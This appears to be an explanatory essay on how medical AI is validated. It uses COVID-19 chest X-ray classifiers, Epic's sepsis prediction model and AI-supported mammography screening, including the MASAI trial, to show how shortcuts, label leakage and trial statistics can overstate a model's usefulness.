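Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. From 2,212 search results covering January to early October 2020, they read 319 papers in full and judged 61 well enough documented to examine in detail. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, although the reported accuracies of common types of network on X-rays ranged from 88% to 99%.

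Of the 61 papers, 37 used deep learning. Of those 37, 29 had no external validation and 30 had no robustness or sensitivity analysis. Several papers used children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19, so a network could have scored well by telling children from adults. One team tested its model on a dataset that contained its training images, though the team believed the data were external.

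The review assessed the studies but did not run the models on new patients. A good model may have been among the 61, or in one of the 258 papers that Roberts and colleagues excluded after reading them. But a doctor would have had no way to identify it, and so no good reason to believe its outputs.

### Two meanings of robustness

*Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) quotes an international standard that defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No set of tests could establish that, so in practice researchers have to say which changes they tested.

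Durán and Formanek use the term for agreement among different models, an idea that the biologist Richard Levins defended in 1966. He argued that every model of a population contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications give similar results, the results probably don't depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. In *Epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris counts Michael Weisberg among the philosophers who think such agreement can confirm a conclusion, and Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober among those who disagree.

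Orzack and Sober object that deriving the same result from several sets of assumptions provides no new evidence about the world. In *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, Lehtinen thinks they are right if only direct evidence for the shared result counts. He adds that models usually have other results too, and observations that support those may indirectly support the shared one.

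The objection applies with particular force to networks trained on the same images. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. A positive result then means a 50% chance of pneumonia. If a second classifier with the same accuracy makes its errors independently and also returns a positive, the chance rises to 90%:

(0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.90

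But if both classifiers respond to the same marker and always agree, the second result adds nothing and the chance is still 50%. Harris (2025) notes in *Robustness Reexamined* that accounts of robustness typically rely on probabilistic independence, which networks with shared training data may lack.

In the COVID-19 experiments, DeGrave and colleagues also trained two simpler models, and both had the same kind of performance gap between familiar and outside images as the main network. All three could have agreed that a patient had COVID-19 because of the same irrelevant cue. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that the choice of network had a limited effect, while changing the data had a very large one. Agreement between networks trained at different hospitals with separately produced labels would be stronger evidence.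 Agreement with a laboratory test for the virus would be better still, because the test does not use the X-ray.

### What each test can miss

Researchers can move a marker, crop an image or alter its brightness and see whether the output changes. These tests can show that a particular cue matters, but they cannot reveal a cue that nobody thought to alter. Edited images may also look unlike any real X-ray, which makes a changed output hard to interpret. Formal proofs cover every change within a limit, but the limit is usually too small to include a different scanner or posture.

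Developers can train a network on X-rays from several hospitals and test it on one they left out. This would expose a network that relied on Mount Sinai's metal token, but not one that relied on a cue common to all the hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, and many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the tube already in place. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than a thin layer of air.

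Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax X-rays in a test show a chest tube, and the network detects 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86%, and it may be about the same at every hospital that collects its images the same way. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet had a tube inserted, its sensitivity would be 50%.

Comparing patients with and without tubes would reveal this immediately, but only if someone had recorded which X-rays showed tubes. Standard subgroup analyses use information hospitals already hold, such as age and sex. For groups nobody has labelled, a radiologist has to go through the missed cases and identify what they have in common.

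Clinical notes can help define more useful groups. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used these notes to estimate how likely each diagnosis was before the X-ray. Models tended to have lower AUCs among patients with a higher prior probability. Performance also fell when the researchers matched or reweighted patients so that clinical context no longer predicted the label. Some of the models' apparent skill may therefore have come from separating obviously low-risk patients from high-risk ones, whereas doctors need more help distinguishing among patients who are all suspected of having the condition.

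**Retraining with different random seeds.** A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested networks for several tasks, including medical imaging, that differed only in arbitrary training choices such as the seed. The networks did equally well on ordinary test cases held back from training but differed on stress tests for particular weaknesses. Underspecification means that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many possible networks a developer ends up with.

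The COVID-19 results show a similar pattern. In one direction of the experiment, the standard deviation of the AUC across repeated training runs was 0.003 on familiar images and 0.05 on outside images. Each run also used a different random split of the data, so the seed was not the only source of variation. A developer who trained one network and tested it only on familiar images could not know whether it was one of the better or worse ones on outside images.

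*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends this concern to claims that one medical imaging model beats another. It adds variation between random training seeds to a calculation of how often such claims are false. If retraining changes a model's AUC with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two separately trained copies of the same model has a standard deviation of about 0.028. Another model's lead of 0.02 would then be weak evidence that its design is better.

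Retraining a network with different random seeds can fail to reveal a shortcut that every copy learns. Where the source of an image almost perfectly predicts the diagnosis, training rewards every copy for using it, so close agreement between the copies would be falsely reassuring.

### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images or on images paired with text, and adapt it to a diagnostic task. More varied training data might make a model less dependent on one hospital's practices. Several studies from 2026 test this as an open question.

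*From Adults to Children* (2026) compares six foundation models with two conventional networks on transfer from adult to child X-rays. Children's chests look different from adults', and most public collections consist largely of adult X-rays. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) examines models that learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports. These models can also learn shortcuts from the reports, because hospitals differ in how they write reports as well as in how they take images.

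Pretraining also makes a fair test harder to arrange, since images from a supposedly new hospital may already be in the training data. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) is about how to choose among six models for a hospital that has no labelled X-rays. The study used PadChest, a dataset from a Spanish hospital, as its test because none of the models had trained on those images. It also removed many healthy patients from the NIH data to raise the share with pneumonia from 1.3% to 30%. This is reasonable for comparing models, but positive predictive values calculated from those images would be far too high for an ordinary hospital.

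Some imaging models perform nearly as well on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six studies in which the losses were mostly small. For example, the AUC of a model that distinguished COVID-19, influenza and normal lungs on CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of a commercial prostate MRI system fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Six studies are too few to establish what is typical, and none of them used chest X-rays.

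Time can affect a classifier's performance as much as location. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) tested an existing COVID-19 model on 5,893 more recent patients, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

External tests were once very rare but are becoming more common. Marconi and Cabitza searched leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 239 machine-learning articles (3.7%) reported external validation, 232 of them in the last five years. The search covered only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it would have missed articles that mentioned external validation only in the main text.

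Some shortcuts can be prevented before training begins. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, so that a network cannot tell the diagnosis from the hospital alone. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers software that checks large collections for problems and flags images for manual review. It also warns that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning. If the new images have the same link between source and disease, training on them reinforces the shortcut.

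Corrections for unfairness may also stop working at another hospital. Suppose a network misses 20% of pneumonia cases in women and 10% in men, and the developer lowers the threshold for women until both figures are 10%. That threshold is based on women's scores at one hospital, and different scanners or patients elsewhere could shift the scores and bring the difference back, or reverse it. Even two networks trained and corrected in the same way could differ in fairness, since the 2020 work on underspecification found that it affects fairness too.

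The second hospital would need to measure the miss rates again for each group. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points would require 138 cases per group. At Indiana's prevalence of 1%, finding that many would take nearly 14,000 X-rays of women and the same number of men.

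## The Epic sepsis model: wide use without outside testing

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and one in three patients who die in an American hospital had it during their stay, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022). Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Hospitals therefore want software that monitors every patient and warns staff.

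Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, released its sepsis prediction program, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. The model used a fairly simple statistical formula to turn entries in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculated every 20 minutes. Staff received an alert when the score reached a threshold chosen by the hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It also says that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's records software, so they could add the model to a system they already had. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*, a University of Texas case study, reports that Epic paid hospitals that adopted the model.

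By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had Epic's sepsis model. University of Michigan researchers, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, pointed out that nobody outside the company had yet published a test of it.

### The Michigan test

Those researchers, Andrew Wong and colleagues, published their own test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They studied adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital, between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). The researchers decided who had sepsis by applying criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to the medical records. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

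Mind Matters (2021) gives the number of stays with an alert and the number with both an alert and sepsis. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in all, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Without the score, a doctor could have put any patient's chance of sepsis at 6.6%. An alert raised that to 12%, and no alert lowered it only to 5.4%. The AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

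These figures imply about 22 flagged admissions a day, of which two or three involved sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of those patients. Pew reports that only 7% of patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not promptly treated with antibiotics.

### Epic's reply

Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the study described a hypothetical scenario that left out the validation and tuning hospitals need to do before using the model, and that other research had reached different results.

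A different threshold would not have helped much. Because the model's AUC was 0.63, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would have made it miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Retraining the model on local data could have improved its ranking of patients, but the first version had fixed coefficients, so hospitals could change only the threshold and how staff responded to alerts.

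Epic had a better argument about the definition of sepsis. It had trained the model to predict which patients doctors would later bill as sepsis cases, while the Michigan study used a different definition. Another hospital that defined sepsis by billing codes found an AUC of 0.83, in line with Epic's own figures. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Both AUCs can be correct because they measure performance on different targets, but a doctor at the bedside wants to know which patients are becoming ill.

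### Label leakage

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that exists only because someone already suspects the diagnosis. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, the score could rise and trigger an alert about a patient the doctor was already treating.

Imagine a program that only checks whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. If doctors order them for 76% of patients with sepsis and 15% of everyone else, the program has a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 85% and an AUC of about 0.8. No doctor would learn anything from it. (The 76% is a real figure from Michigan, but the 15% is invented.)

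Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. They then evaluated the same model three times, discarding more of its later predictions each time.

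| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alert with a predictive value of 5% gave doctors almost no information. The second row uses the standard method for testing such models, but it still overstates the model's usefulness because in 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had begun to act before the patient met the formal criteria.

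Early predictions are also harder, so leakage may not explain the whole fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Over half of the Epic model's fall might therefore be due to the difficulty of early prediction, and the rest to its dependence on what doctors did.

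The method may also have somewhat understated both models' performance. The researchers used each patient's highest score in the test period. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, whereas those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score. This could help explain why an AUC fell below 0.5.

Results elsewhere were also poor. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. The model had a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on another study, which found that the model's performance varied among hospitals and was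 worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers usually count an infection as suspected when doctors have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes.

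Three evaluations appeared in 2026. The largest, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered four American health systems and again had Andrew Wong as first author. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three Tufts hospitals near Boston.

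| Study | Encounters | Trained locally? | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 15% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one. In the largest study, all four health systems kept the old model running in the background on the same patients. Its AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84, and its predictive values were 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. The Tufts result suggests that most of the improvement came from the new design rather than local training, although the patients were different.

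Leakage seems to be much less of a problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, counting only predictions made before antibiotics or cultures made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition. Counting only those made before the first lactate test reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the result depends partly on which order is taken as the first sign that doctors suspect sepsis.

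Doctors' behaviour also affects the reference standard. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts only patients who received antibiotics and a culture. If neither the doctors nor the model noticed a patient's sepsis, the study would count the model as correct. At the hospitals where staff could see the alerts, an alert might also have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis had not changed since the new model arrived. The other two teams avoided the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from staff.

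The model's AUC depends on the definition of sepsis. Among the same patients at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.89), 3,881 under a CDC definition (0.85) and 2,366 under one based on Medicare's rules (0.94). The AUC also depends on which patients are included. People who went home from the emergency department made up 68% of encounters, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. As with some chest X-ray models, patients at obviously low risk probably raised the overall figure.

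Accurate warnings can still come too late. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read accounts of eight real cases recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before patients met that definition. The median warning could therefore come more than three hours after a careful doctor would have acted. The clinicians were reading selected cases, probably with fewer distractions than on a ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

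### Counting patients and counting alerts

The new model produces a score every 15 minutes, or 480 scores for a patient who stays five days. Most studies compare only the highest score from each stay with whether the patient developed sepsis. But a nurse responds to individual alerts and wants to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon.

Tuttle and colleagues calculated the results two ways. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they checked each hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues similarly found that staff at their four health systems would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

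So many false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention. Hospitals often respond by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce interruptions but note that it can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. At Tufts, simulating an eight-hour mute lowered the average AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

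Low predictive values are common among sepsis models, partly because few patients have sepsis at any given moment. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* describes another model with a predictive value of 11%, slightly below the first Epic model's 12% in Michigan. But it found 70% of cases, compared with 33% for Epic's. Only 3.2% of patients in its study population had sepsis, so its alerts more than tripled the probability of sepsis, while Epic's nearly doubled it. Some of its false alarms may also have been useful, since 29% of flagged patients had a sepsis-related test, treatment or outcome within 48 hours.

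### Did patients do better?

When Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had reported benefits to patients. Better outcomes would be a good answer to criticism of the model's AUC, because a model that predicts poorly could still make staff more alert to sepsis.

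Dutta and colleagues, however, know of only one study that reported a potential improvement in outcomes with Epic's model. Cull and colleagues compared deaths before and after one hospital introduced alerts from the model's first version, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis, and a campaign against sepsis can lead doctors to diagnose milder cases.

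Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and 200 die. After the hospital introduces the alerts, doctors also diagnose 500 milder cases a year, of whom ten die. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, and the odds of death fall by about 35%, although the alerts have not saved anyone.

A comparison group treated at the same time would solve this problem. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised study by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department. It focused on how quickly patients received antibiotics, which is useful to know but does not directly measure survival. Researchers have also studied patient outcomes with two rival systems, TREWS and COMPOSER. In 2022 Halamka and Cerrato thought two new studies of sepsis algorithms were strong enough to suggest that the algorithms might be ready for "prime time". But good results for TREWS or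 COMPOSER would not show that Epic's model works. Wong and colleagues note that both generally had better accuracy figures than Epic's second version, and their own study was not designed to measure that version's effect on deaths.

A randomised trial with deaths as the outcome would be large but feasible. If 10% of patients with sepsis die and alerts could reduce that to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 patients with sepsis in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of sepsis cases in the 2021 Michigan study, enrolling both groups would take a little over two years. Mass General Brigham would have enough patients in about six months. A trial that randomised whole wards, so that the same staff did not treat both groups, would need more patients.

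### Users and track records

In May 2025, nearly four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 125 health care organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The first version was the worse model but had more users on both dates, so the number of users was a misleading indicator of quality.

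Durán and Formanek's indicator is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, so someone must have recorded whether each one succeeded. Epic's customer numbers don't include those results. They mainly show that the model was easy to add to hospitals' existing records system. Hospitals may also have taken reassurance from each other's decisions. If 300 hospitals adopt a model and none checks its alerts against later diagnoses, the last hospital has no more evidence that the model works than the first did.

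Even careful records can mislead once staff act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics prevent organ damage, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the hospital records a false alarm. The old model ran silently at the four health systems, which allowed a comparison of accuracy, but measuring whether the alerts benefit patients would require a comparison with patients treated without alerts.

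A track record also applies to a particular version of the software, so the first Epic model's failures and years on the market are weak evidence about the second. With local training, 95 organisations may be using 95 slightly different models. The thresholds needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

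Performance can also change while the software stays the same. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022) describes a sepsis algorithm trained on intensive-care data from 2008 to 2010. Its AUC was 0.73 at first but had fallen below 0.60 by the end of 2015, so years of use would have been a reason to check it again rather than trust it more.

Sepsis is easier to monitor than retinopathy because cases are common in large hospitals and the outcome is usually known within days. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week, with an average of about 240 cases per week, and detected no drift over five and a half months. A hospital with 100 cases a year could measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about ten percentage points, so it would need to combine its results with those of similar hospitals using the same version. It should also count its alerts, because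 they could overwhelm staff without any change in the AUC. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which Epic's first model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well but produced very different numbers of alerts.

Monitoring also has to include missed cases, which produce no alert for anyone to question. Pew notes that nobody was required to report centrally when faulty AI led to poor care. The researchers in Michigan found the 1,709 missed cases only because they checked every patient's records, including those from the 31,484 stays without an alert.

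## Breast screening: two generations of AI and what trials added

Some 20 years before Epic's sepsis model, radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD) to help them read mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes use to find cancer early. Like the sepsis model, CAD spread through American hospitals before anyone knew whether patients benefited. The software marks suspicious areas on the image, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

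The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* says that the FDA first approved CAD for mammography in 1998 and that Medicare was paying for it by 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms. Programs based on neural networks have since replaced CAD in research, and one has been tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

### Why CAD looked promising

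Much of the early evidence for CAD came from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret stored mammograms with and without the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. In 31 of these, the woman was found to have cancer after her screening mammogram had been read as normal. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of their readings of these 31 cases without CAD and in 42.1% with it. But with CAD they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

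About a quarter of the cases in this study had cancer, compared with perhaps five in 1,000 women in a screening programme. If CAD had the same effects in screening, radiologists would find about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 women (0.099 × 5) and recall about 70 more healthy women (0.070 × 995). That is roughly 140 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found, which makes the ten-point gain in sensitivity look much less attractive.

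Radiologists may also respond to the marks differently in a reader study, because they know nobody will have a biopsy as a result. In a clinic, they have to dismiss nearly all of the marks. There were about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer, according to the US National Institutes of Health press release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007).

### CAD in ordinary clinics

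The NIH release describes Joshua Fenton and colleagues' study of 222,135 women who had mammograms at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare results there before and after. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had used CAD for about four-fifths of them.

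| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

In the seven facilities, radiologists recalled many more women after adopting CAD but found almost the same number of cancers. Fenton and colleagues estimated that for each additional cancer found because of CAD, 156 women had an unnecessary recall and 14 an unnecessary biopsy. The recall figure is close to the 140 obtained by converting the reader study's results to a screening population, so the excess recalls could have been predicted from that study.

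Their study was limited because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at the seven facilities after they adopted CAD, too few to rule out a useful gain in sensitivity. The radiologists were also new to the software and mostly read film. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports on a rival study by Gromet, who found that CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls.

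Lehman and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses. They studied digital mammograms, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure or in any group of women. The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it were less sensitive with it (83.3% versus 89.6%), although this was a subgroup result and the researchers advised caution. The radiologists may have paid less attention to areas that the software had not marked.

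In England, where two radiologists read each mammogram, the randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested whether CAD could replace one of them. Of the 31,057 women, 28 in every 30 had their mammograms read both by two radiologists and by one radiologist with CAD. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one with CAD found 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9% compared with 3.4%. CAD might therefore save a second radiologist's time in England without benefiting American women, whose mammograms usually had only one reader already.

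By 2015 Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD. In a commentary that MDedge adapted, Fenton urged Congress to end Medicare payments for it. He also argued that society should not invest widely in new medical technologies until large studies had proved that they work in practice.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

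An early safety analysis of the trial found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The control group had two readings per woman, which implies about 1.12 per woman in the AI group (2 × 0.56), so only about one mammogram in eight had a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, examined the cancers that screening had found. The AI group had 29% more of them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

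The final report came out in January 2026, after every woman had completed two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the figures below. The first row can be calculated from the others. In the AI group, the 82 missed cancers were 19.5% of the total, so the total was about 420 and screening found about 338.

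| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity was higher with AI at all ages and breast densities. Dense tissue can hide a tumour. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

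### Interval cancers and overdiagnosis

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. For women at their last scheduled screening, MASAI counted cancers diagnosed within two years. Radiologists missed some interval cancers that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew too quickly for any reader to have caught them. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, so preventing them is one of the main purposes of screening.

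The number of cancers found at screening is a less trustworthy measure because of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Suppose a program finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and all of these extra cancers are harmless. Its detection rate and sensitivity both rise, because each extra cancer counts as a correct detection, but the women have surgery they did not need. The number of interval cancers stays the same, because none of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms between screenings.

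In MASAI, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Some may have been slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have found, and were treated earlier as a result. Others may have been overdiagnosed, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is somewhat reassuring, although small invasive cancers can also be harmless.

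The higher sensitivity doesn't settle the matter, because sensitivity can rise without a fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers.

The next round of screening should help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If AI found dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women next time. They should see no such drop if the extra cancers were harmless ones that would otherwise have stayed undetected.

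### Is "12% fewer interval cancers" established?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with AI was not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so they would call AI non-inferior if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates (AI to double reading) was below 1.20.

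The observed ratio was 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88, which is where the figure of 12% comes from. An approximate confidence interval needs only the two counts:

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.66 to 1.19

The published interval is 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its target because the upper end is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers with AI to an 18% increase, including no difference. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 82 and 93 would occur by chance about 41% of the time (p = 0.41).

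The best single estimate is therefore a 12% reduction, but this is not established. Lund University's headline nevertheless refers to "fewer missed cancer cases", and The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* goes further than the evidence allows. Researchers would need about 1.2 million women, 11 times as many as in MASAI, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

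The same caution applies to the more dangerous interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 versus 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 versus 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). These categories overlap, since one cancer can belong to all three. Gommers and colleagues report the differences only descriptively, and even the largest, in aggressive subtypes, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11).

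Non-inferiority is still valuable here because radiologists did 44% less reading. At the upper end of the confidence interval, a programme that switched to AI would have about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A health service with too few radiologists might accept that risk, especially since the best estimate is about 21 fewer. Statistics cannot determine how large a margin is acceptable, just as they cannot determine the right threshold for ovarian surgery.

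### How far the MASAI result extends

The trial took place in one country and tested one version of one product. The radiologists were experienced, and a less experienced radiologist reading alone might rely too heavily on the software. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether AI worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

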